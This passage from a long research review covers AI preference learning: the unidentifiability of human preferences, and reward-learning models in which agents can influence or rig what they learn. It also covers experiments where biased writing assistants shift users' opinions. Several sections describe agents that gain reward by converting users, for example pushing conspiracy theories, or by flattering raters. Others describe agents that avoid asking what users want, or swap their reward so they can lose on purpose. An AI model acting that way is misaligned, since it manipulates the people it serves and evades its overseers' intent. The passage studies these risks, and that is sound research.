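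Blair and colleagues compared this with a version that collected judgements and explanations but skipped the reflective conversation. Each participant then labelled 50 scenes, and the researchers used some of these to test how well each version predicted that person's labels. The reflective version was right 68 percent of the time and the other version 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The reflective version was right 65 percent of the time and the other 53 percent.

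The reflective system's advantage over ordinary machine learning depended on the task. In the apple study, it used four examples and beat a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels, which reached 59 percent. In the car study, the corresponding network reached 79 percent and clearly beat the reflective system, which used six examples. People agreed with one another more about the car, and Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps most when people differ and data is scarce.

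The better predictions could mean either that reflection brought out what people already thought or that it changed their minds, because the participants labelled their scenes after the conversation. If the system had talked somebody into caring about garbage collection, it would also have predicted her later labels better than a version that had never seen that conversation. The interviews suggest that something like this happened to some people. Five of the 21 reconsidered their idea of respect after seeing the features the system suggested, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues accept this, since they hold that people construct preferences in new situations, though they also describe reflection as turning "latent values into concrete preferences".

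An agent designer who holds the latent view would want each participant to label some scenes before the conversation as well as after it. If the reflective version also predicted the earlier labels better, it would have captured a standard the participant already had, but if it predicted only the later ones better, the conversation had probably changed that standard.

### Why watching is not enough

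All these methods assume that the agent knows roughly how people go wrong when they pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if it doesn't. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into actions and contains all their good reasoning, biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(R), and has to infer both *p* and R from it.

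Suppose the manager always opens the short report. She may prefer it and choose sensibly, prefer the long one and reliably choose the wrong report, or have no preference and open the short one out of habit. Each explanation pairs a reward function (what she wants) with a planner (how she acts on what she wants), and all three predict the same clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

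Observing the user more doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the agent knows what she would do in every situation. The paper also shows that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits everything it has seen makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, gives an agent almost no reason to reject the idea that the manager always picks what she hates, even though that idea seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the perverse explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it just reverses two signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function.

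Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable may even be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. They mention the experiment in which digits from social security numbers shifted what students would pay, and ask why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Later failures to repeat that result make this harder, since researchers don't agree on how large the effect is for any product.

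Explanations with identical predictions can still call for different actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, notes that in physics, two theories that always predict the same data work equally well. An agent, however, has to act for the manager. Under one explanation it should give her the short report, under another the long one, and under the third it has no reason to favour either. The third matters most for whether her preference already existed, because it means her clicks can't establish that she has a preference at all.

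### Replies to the impossibility result

The inference can still work in practice despite the proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim otherwise. People work out what their friends want every day and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err that they could not have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small number of them into the agent, though there is disagreement about which ones to include.

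Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, an idea known as resource rationality. A manager who skims her report on a busy morning is saving effort, but no sensible way of doing so would lead her to pick the worst option every time, so the assumption rules out the perverse planner. Under this assumption, the agent would also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, and would trust the request the manager made after a week more than the list she gave on the first day. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and doubted that anyone could carry it out, partly because it seemed to require human goals to match those of evolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't seem to need that, since they assume only that people use their time and brainpower well in pursuing whatever goals they have.

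Another approach is to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. One such method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the agent still needs some limit on which errors are possible, or it may learn the wrong ones. Irrationality causes trouble when the agent doesn't know about it, but it can help when the agent does. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that some biases, such as short-sightedness, make behaviour vary more with the reward function, so an agent with the right model can learn more from a short-sighted person than from a perfectly rational one.

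An agent can also learn about a person's preferences by designing the tasks she faces. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites earlier work showing that this can identify a fully rational person's reward function. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this extends to biased people. It models a user who learns by trial which of several options works best, but misperceives some of the results. Suppose the manager's long report is useful on 40 percent of mornings, and she wrongly judges it useful on half of the others. She will think it is useful on 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent of mornings, and her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased manager whose report is useful 70 percent of the time.

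Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices should never update its initial belief about which manager it is dealing with. In their simulations, that belief stayed at 0.5 and statistical classifiers did no better than chance, even with 800 choices. The belief also stays fixed in the example where people keep whatever they see first, but the cause here is a bias in how the user sees results. She may have had a definite preference for a useful report throughout.

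Intervening helped when the user had confirmation bias, modeled as discounting failures more heavily the more she already trusts an option. The observer made her chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gave up on it, while a biased one discounted the failures and stayed with it. The observer could clearly tell the two types apart within 16 rounds when it also dictated the choices, and within 27 when it let the user choose. But the test doesn't work for every bias. If a user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, the observer learns nothing from forcing failures.

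These were simulations, and Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the test for real users. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and they say agents should never fabricate outcomes. They want experiments on people to be low-stakes and consensual, with evidence the user can check. At the clinic, the agent could ask the manager for permission to swap the two layouts every other day for two weeks, explain why, and let her switch back at any time.

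## When an AI agent takes a preference it shaped for one it found

An agent that assumes a fixed reward function can become almost certain that the clinic manager always wanted her report as a list, even if she came to like lists only because the agent showed her one first. It won't discover the mistake, because she now sincerely prefers the list.

The error also spreads when the agent uses lists for the weekly summary and the staff rota. A manager who has grown used to lists will probably approve, and the agent counts this as new evidence, although her approval is partly a result of its own first draft. Since the agent is already sure, it has no reason to offer her a chart, so she never finds out whether she could have liked one.

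A worse problem than misread evidence arises when developers train an agent to earn as much approval as possible and its actions can change what people approve of. Changing their preferences may then be the easiest way to earn approval, and training can favour this even if no developer intended it.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step, which has one reward function for scoring every step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

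- *S* is the set of states that the world can be in, such as which report is on the manager's screen.
- Θ (theta) is the set of evaluative states that the person can be in. Each evaluative state θ covers everything about her that affects how she scores the agent's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions that the agent can take.
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to evaluative state θ′, if the agent takes action a when they are in s and θ.
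- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives in evaluative state θ to the step from s to s′ by action a.

Because *T* covers both θ and s, an action can change the person as well as the world. A single step can also have several scores, since the manager might score Monday's report differently on Friday than on Monday. Before the agent can maximize its total score, somebody has to decide which scores count toward it.

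Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system decides at each step whether to show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while leaving him alone returns him to his natural state or keeps him there. In his natural state he scores being shown conspiracy theories −100 and being left alone 10, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores them 100 and −100.

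Suppose there are three steps, and the agent's score for each step is Bob's reaction at the time. If it leaves him alone throughout, it scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it scores −100 for the first step, while he is still his natural self, and 100 for each of the next two, for a total of 100. So the agent scores higher by turning him into somebody he didn't want to become. With only two steps, it would score −100 + 100 = 0 by changing him and 20 by leaving him alone, so changing him gives the higher score only when there are at least three steps.

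| What the agent does for three steps | Scored by Bob's reaction at each step | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Scoring people's reactions as they happen can reward an agent for changing their preferences, even though it sounds respectful. Developers do roughly this when they train a recommender system to collect clicks over a long period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two evaluative states and no way back from the second. If the agent can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could before, then an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because the gain keeps accumulating and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

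This suggests making agents short-sighted, and an agent that planned only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But users score clickbait highly at first and then grow disillusioned with everything the system recommends, so an agent that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. No single planning length removes every incentive to influence people.

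Approval people give afterwards is no safer. If the agent's score depends only on how Bob judges the result at the end, the agent can raise it in one step by showing him conspiracy theories, which make him someone who scores them 100. Leaving him as he is would score only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements is close to this, because raters compare answers after reading them, and an answer that flatters or misleads the rater can win.

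### Holding a person to her first preferences

An agent could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. It would gain nothing by converting Bob, since natural Bob scores three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. But this rule preserves whatever Bob wanted when the agent learned his reward function. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovered by chance, the agent would do best to convert him back, whatever he now said. Relearning his reward function periodically may not help, because if the agent has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

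A less exotic case is a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Similarly, the clinic manager's agent would hold her to the twelve fields she asked for on the first Monday. That would be absurd if she had only misjudged how long twelve fields take to read, because the agent would be treating her correction of a mistake as if someone had tampered with her preferences.

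An agent that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An agent that scores by his ambition will urge him to take up poetry. Once he does, he dislikes it and rates each further step −10. The agent keeps him writing poetry anyway, because it still scores by his original ambition.

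Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the state and going back to a single reward function doesn't solve the problem. If that function scores each step by the person's θ at that step, it is the same rule that converted Bob. Otherwise, the developer still has to choose how to score each step.

The model also doesn't distinguish discovering a preference from constructing one. Because θ includes beliefs, the manager's θ changes when a stopwatch shows her how slowly she reads, just as it would if the agent had persuaded her to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief shouldn't generally count as a change of reward function. They leave the model neutral because current methods for learning reward functions can't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases. They also describe Diana, who is tired and whose AI trainer can nudge her into a workout she will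 be glad of once she is moving. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, but many people who object to what happens to Bob would welcome the nudge.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an agent has influenced someone by comparing how her evaluative states develop with how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing. In Bob's case, the agent has a clear option to do nothing. The manager's agent has no obvious inactive choice to serve as the baseline, because it exists to send her a report, and whichever report it sends first may shape what she wants. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and say that developers should be more cautious when it is.

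### When an agent can't steer what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked what conditions a way of learning a reward function must meet so that an agent that learns and acts at the same time cannot steer it. In their account, a history *h* is the record of everything the agent has done and observed. An environment μ determines how the world would respond to each possible action, and the prior ξ gives the agent's initial probability for each environment. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function after history *h*.

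The stricter of their two conditions is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This holds if there is some η, a fixed assignment of probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every reward function R and every complete history *h*

P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over all environments μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's actions don't appear in η. They can help the agent work out which environment it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is correct there. Learning what somebody wants is then a matter of gathering evidence.

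The weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability after history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point *m* in the interaction,

the sum over all complete histories h of P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, where h_m is the history so far. The agent may affect which reward function it ends up with, but it can't expect to push the result in any particular direction.

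Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both with a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will adopt whatever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so a child who only wants a high score would like the answer to be banking.

| What the child believes at the start | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and banking and medicine are equally likely answers | uninfluenceable |
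| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | unriggable, but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banking and her father will say medicine | riggable |

If the parents agree, it makes no difference whom she asks. If she knows that they disagree, and what each would say, she chooses her career by choosing a parent rather than learning it. If she knows that they disagree but not who would say what, the chance of banking is one half whichever parent she asks, so she can't change the odds. Even then, no fixed fact about her right career lies behind the answers. Take the environment where her mother would say banking and her father would say medicine. If she asks her mother, banking must be right there, and if she asks her father, medicine must be. Both can't hold, so no η exists.

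If the clinic manager's preference is latent, showing her either the short report or the long one first would reveal the same preference, and the agent's learning can be uninfluenceable. If she will come to prefer whichever report she sees first, and the agent knows this, its learning is riggable, because it chooses her preference when it chooses the draft. In the middle case, the two drafts might lead her to different preferences, but the agent can't predict the effect of either one. Randomly showing 400 managers one report or the other first could reveal the riggable case, since the two groups would end up with different average preferences. Equal averages would not show that the process was uninfluenceable, because individual changes could cancel out.

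### What goes wrong when the agent can steer

An agent with a riggable process may choose an outcome that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point whatever career the child ends up in, and that the child already knows what each parent will say. She still asks her mother, because she then scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce such a sacrifice after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does when the agent maximizes the value of the process.

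An agent can sometimes score higher by its own measure if it doesn't ask what people want. In one simulation, an agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked which career it should pursue. Until it asks, its learning process gives each career a probability of one half. So it never asks, goes straight to the money, and calculates its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, which is the correct one here, it has earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. Similarly, an agent that finds long reports easy to write might avoid asking a manager about length if it suspects she would ask for short ones.

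An unriggable learning process doesn't prevent all of this. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. With or without the swap, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

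The two conditions are closer than this suggests. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward functions after every history. In the middle case of the parents, the uninfluenceable process gives the child an odd mixture of goals in each environment, such as one and a half times banking minus half of medicine where both parents say banking, and half of each where they disagree. If her mother says banking, her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the two mixtures is exactly the banker's reward function. An agent that maximizes expected reward would behave identically under either process, so its behaviour can't show whether it is discovering goals that were fixed beforehand or acquiring them by asking.

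Their repair is to have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under some default policy that it doesn't control. They compare two instructions. The first is to maximize whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, which the agent can write for itself. The second is to maximize the one that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The probability of R in environment μ becomes the sum over histories of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), where π now stands for the default policy. In the simulations the default was to ask the mother, so the repaired agent treated her answer as correct.

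The repair works for any learning process, but somebody has to choose the default, and the mathematics gives no reason to think the mother is the better judge. For the manager, the default might be the report she would have settled on if the agent had never sent a draft. But if her preference forms only as she uses the reports, there may be no such report. If the default is to show her the long report first, the agent will serve a preference its designer picked for her.

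Armstrong and colleagues also point out a more general drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, so for an agent to meet the conditions, developers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They would have to give up much of their freedom to correct the agent later, which is a serious problem when people say what they want only after they have seen something.

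### Moving the answers by changing the question

These models assume that an agent can influence people, and the numbers in their examples were chosen rather than measured. The evidence on whether real systems influence people starts with the questions an agent asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change how raters answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to assume some rule by which raters turn their goals into choices. The researchers tested whether they could bring raters closer to that rule instead of adjusting the rule to fit the raters.

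Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Under one rule, raters prefer the clip that earns more points, while under another, based on regret, they prefer the clip whose moves are closer to the best available ones. In a four-move clip, a vehicle that drives away from its goal and picks up three coins scores −4 + 3 = −1, while one that heads straight for the goal without reaching it scores −4. The first rule favours the coin collector, but the regret rule favours the other vehicle because the detour adds eight moves to the trip and gains only three coins.

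In the first experiment, people saw either the points or the regret for each clip, but nobody was told to use them. Each group's answers fitted the rule for the quantity it saw better than a control group's answers did, with 39 to 43 people in each condition. Next, groups of ten learned to work out one of the two quantities and practised using it, and their answers also moved towards the rule they had learned.

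The smallest change was to the wording of the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards the points rule by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers in the intended direction, and one significantly moved them towards a different rule.

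These experiments are better evidence about how people report preferences than about the preferences themselves. The researchers taught everyone the points system beforehand, so participants were applying goals they had been given, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people use a reward function, not the function itself. The three questions also aren't equivalent. Someone can sensibly pick the coin collector for its "immediate outcomes" and the other vehicle for its "decision-making", because those are different questions. The danger is that software may record either answer simply as what the person prefers. An agent that asks the manager which report "reads better" and another that asks which one "tells you more" could record opposite preferences even though she hasn't changed her mind.

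Raters may also have their own aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people adjust their answers when they believe their answers will train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to showing a change in what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing for one side, while a control group wrote without suggestions. Five hundred independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant's side affected both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

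The posts alone would be weak evidence, since a person in a hurry might accept a sentence she doesn't believe. The survey is stronger evidence because participants answered it without suggestions. According to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023), even participants who spent several minutes on their paragraphs wrote heavily influenced ones, which suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

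*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes in the survey again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were again unaware of what was happening. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People often hold firmer views on these topics than on the layout of a report, so the effect doesn't seem to require that they start without an opinion.

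Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports two further findings that suggest the participants weren't simply learning. Suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did. If the shift had come only from new facts and reasons, reading the arguments should have worked about as well. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift either, although anyone who had merely taken the suggestions as evidence would have had reason to discount them. The researchers attribute the shift to people writing the biased view themselves, which can change their attitude to it. This resembles the experiments with swapped photographs, in which people came to prefer a face after explaining a choice they had never made.

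A rival explanation is that people pay closer attention to a suggestion than to an argument on a page, because they have to decide whether to accept it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such an assistant, offers some support for this. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Suppose someone agrees with four arguments for social media and four against it, but sees only the four in favour. She can sincerely accept all four, write a favourable post, and answer the survey more favourably without adopting any new beliefs.

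On that account, the assistant draws out ideas people already had but creates the balance among them. This is the most awkward possibility for an agent that relies on approval, because every approval would be accurate. The clinic manager may like each feature the agent proposes and still end up with a report that gives speed far more weight than she would have given it had someone else chosen the proposals. *Reactive Writers* can't show that people's views shift this way, because the study was not strictly causal, and its findings may apply only to assistants that take a side.

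*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) examines single-word suggestions, but it cites earlier findings that longer ones, up to whole paragraphs, may have more influence on the opinions people express. A full report drafted by an agent is at the long end of that range, though the participants in these studies were not commissioning a system for their own use.

### Taking the suggestion for one's own idea

The writing experiments suggest that people usually can't tell which of their wishes came from the system, so an agent can't rely on asking them which wishes to discount. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told AIhub that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" but feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. The review by Ram and colleagues also described users who came to believe that a design tool's idea was their own.

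Few systems record who suggested what, and such a record would help only in part. Ram and colleagues note that a system can also shape the goal by silently filling in a default. If the manager's agent sorted appointments by time from the first day and she never changed the setting, no log of suggestions and replies would show that the agent chose the order. Ram and colleagues track only who determined the system's understanding of what the user wants, not how the user's own attitudes arose.

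### Whether the change lasts

None of these experiments shows a lasting change. The writing studies surveyed attitudes after the task, and when AIhub reported on the first of them, the team still planned to study how long the shift lasts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest, testing whether training carries over from the delivery vehicle to a spaceship with a different points system. Training in the points rule carried over, but training in regret did not, probably because it tired people out. This test changed the task within one study and did not follow up with participants weeks later.

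There is reason to expect an agent's influence on a preference to fade somewhat. A week later, the students who chose between imaginary jobs gave ratings close to their original ones. *When Stereotypes GTG* notes that, outside of writing, showing people examples that contradict a stereotype can briefly shift their implicit biases, but lasting change is hard to produce. Weaker attitudes are easier to change, and a preference about the layout of a report is presumably weak.

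However, an agent can benefit from changing a preference even if the change isn't permanent. Bob goes back to his natural state as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, but the system still does best by converting him because it can renew the effect at every step. The manager's agent sends a report every morning. If each report slightly strengthens her liking for its style, the preference could last for years and still disappear within two weeks of the agent being switched off.

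An agent's memory can also prolong a passing preference. Ram and colleagues distinguish systems that let a stated wish lose influence over time from those that keep acting on it until the user withdraws it, and they find that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. Suppose the manager says at the end of a demonstration that she loves the chart, but a week later she no longer cares. An agent that stored her remark as a standing instruction will keep sending charts, and she may never object and may get used to them.

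## Which of a person's changing preferences count as their intent

If an agent's drafts can form a preference, "do what the principal wants" is an incomplete instruction, because someone still has to decide which of her wants the agent should follow. The clinic manager sincerely wanted twelve fields on the first Monday and sincerely wanted four a week later. Her case is fairly easy, since hardly anyone would insist on the twelve. Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a harder one. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

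### The earlier request or the later one

Suppose the agent follows the preference a person had before the encounter. Alice's assistant refuses the fast food, which seems to be the point of her first request. The manager's agent keeps sending twelve fields, which nobody wants any more. The cases differ because Alice expected to change her mind and left instructions about it, and the manager did not. So an earlier preference could bind the agent only when the person asked for it to. This helps, but Alice may have changed her mind about being bound, perhaps because her doctor has told her she is well. The agent then has to choose between her earlier and later views on which of her preferences it should follow.

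Suppose instead that the agent follows whatever the person wants at the moment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalized assistants already do this by targeting the preferences they currently infer. The manager gets four fields as soon as she asks for them. Alice gets her fast food, and her first request has no effect. An agent scored this way also has an incentive to change people's preferences, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

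A third possibility is to use the preference a person has at the end. That works for the manager, who settled on four fields after trying both reports. But Carroll and colleagues also imagine an assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her bad diet, and in the end she is truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might have found this horrifying, but by her final preference the assistant did nothing wrong.

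### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, meaning eight ways of combining a person's changing scores into one total for the agent to maximize. Four of them came up earlier: scoring each step by the person's reaction at the time, by her final preferences or by her initial ones, and looking only one step ahead. The other four are attempts to do better:

- *Natural shifts* scores each step by the preferences she would have had at that point if the agent had done nothing, so that she can develop instead of staying as she was on the first day.
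- *Constrained real-time reward* uses her reactions at the time, but allows only behaviour under which her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the agent.
- *Privileged reward* uses one set of preferences that somebody has picked as the correct one.
- *ParetoUD* allows the agent to act only if every set of preferences she could come to have would score the result at least as high as inaction.

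They work out what an agent would do under each objective in several small examples. The table shows four of these for people who start in their ordinary state: Bob, the would-be poet, the reader who grows disillusioned with clickbait, and Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise.

| Objective | Bob | Would-be poet | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction at the time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Serves news until the last step | Nudges her |
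| Final preferences | Converts him | Urges him on until the last step | Serves news | Nudges her |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Serves clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| One step ahead | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Serves clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Urges him on | Serves clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Serves news | Leaves her alone |
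| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Serves news | Leaves her alone |

The table has no row for privileged reward because the agent's behaviour depends on whose preferences someone picks. If they pick the poet's ambition, the agent still urges him into a life he will hate.

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row because their examples have the same numbers, so no objective in the table fits the view that the agent should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that a better model would include whatever makes the two cases different, but answer that eliciting everything relevant would be very hard in practice. They also allow that Diana may have every right to stay on the couch.

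The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is the strictest form of the idea that an agent should do only what all of a person's possible selves accept. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. Among such policies, the agent must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other policy scores higher under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another. An advantage is that nobody has to add together scores from the different preferences a person holds at different times.

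Suppose using the reports could lead the manager in the earlier example to give ease a weight of either 2 or 6.

| | Ease counts 2 | Ease counts 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original twelve-field report | 15 | 27 |
| Twelve fields, better layout | 23 | 51 |
| Four fields | 22 | 58 |

If the original report is what she gets when the agent does nothing, then either of the others is unambiguously desirable. Both are also Pareto efficient, so the rule doesn't choose between them. If she already gets the better layout, the agent can't switch her to four fields, because she would lose a point under the lower weight. If she already gets four fields, it can't switch her to the better layout. So which of the two she ends up with depends on where she started. The rule also favours the status quo in Alice's case. Her health-conscious self can veto the fast food only because refusing an order counts as doing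 nothing. If the assistant had a standing order for a burger every Friday, her hungry self could veto cancelling it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that they would often permit only inaction. When only inaction is permitted, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the comparison shows that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

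### Why neither self is an obvious judge

The choice would be easier if either the earlier or the later self were better placed to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt the earlier one. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses choices, such as becoming a parent, that can change people in two ways. The first change is epistemic, meaning that a person learns something only the experience could have taught her. The second is personal, which Paul describes as "substantially revising your core preferences" (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Falling in love for the first time can do both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

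Someone deciding whether to have a child can't rely much on her present preferences, because she doesn't know what being a parent is like and may later judge it by different preferences. The manager faced the same problem on a much smaller scale before spending a week with the report.

Letting the later self decide, because she has lived with the result, doesn't always settle which preference counts. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, discuss a test of this kind for laws and policies, based on whether an intervention makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. A contented parent and a contented childless person can each sincerely say that they chose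 well. If the manager would have grown attached to whichever report she saw first, the agent can't infer from her contentment which one it should have sent. Paul and Sunstein think that comparing people's welfare directly might settle such cases, though the two lives may be hard to measure on one scale.

Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* presents a different answer, in which part of the value of such a choice is discovering what it is like to live with it and with the preferences that result. That gives a person a reason to choose to be changed, but it gives an agent much less reason to choose the change for her.

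The later self can also be content for a bad reason. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which form when people adjust what they want to what they can get. If the manager's software could produce only lists, she might stop wanting a chart and sincerely say so. Elster thought that restoring the missing option could help distinguish adaptation from learning. If she wants a chart again once charts are possible, she had adapted. If she has learned that charts hide the names of the patients she needs to call, she should stick with lists. Not every preference for what is available is suspect, since it can be sensible to stop wanting what one can't have.

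### What she would want on reflection

Another candidate is the preference she would have if she knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learned something, as the manager did if she had only misjudged her reading speed. But if the week changed how much she cares about ease, neither her old weights nor her new ones rest on better information. Alice is a harder case because she may already know what fast food does to her. Thinking longer might lead her back to her first request or persuade her that she had been too strict.

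*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral judgements over time, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The AI should follow later judgements that people have thought through, but it may do better to keep to the earlier ones if people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. The paper concludes that alignment requires knowing why a preference changed, and that researchers still need methods for finding out. The manager's two requests alone don't show why the preference changed.

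### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the search for the right preferences is a mistake. They argue that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that an AI system should therefore follow the norms appropriate to its role. For a narrow tool, these are the standards of its task. For a general-purpose assistant, they are the standards of a good assistant, of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several:

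- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone prefers, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps her to make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
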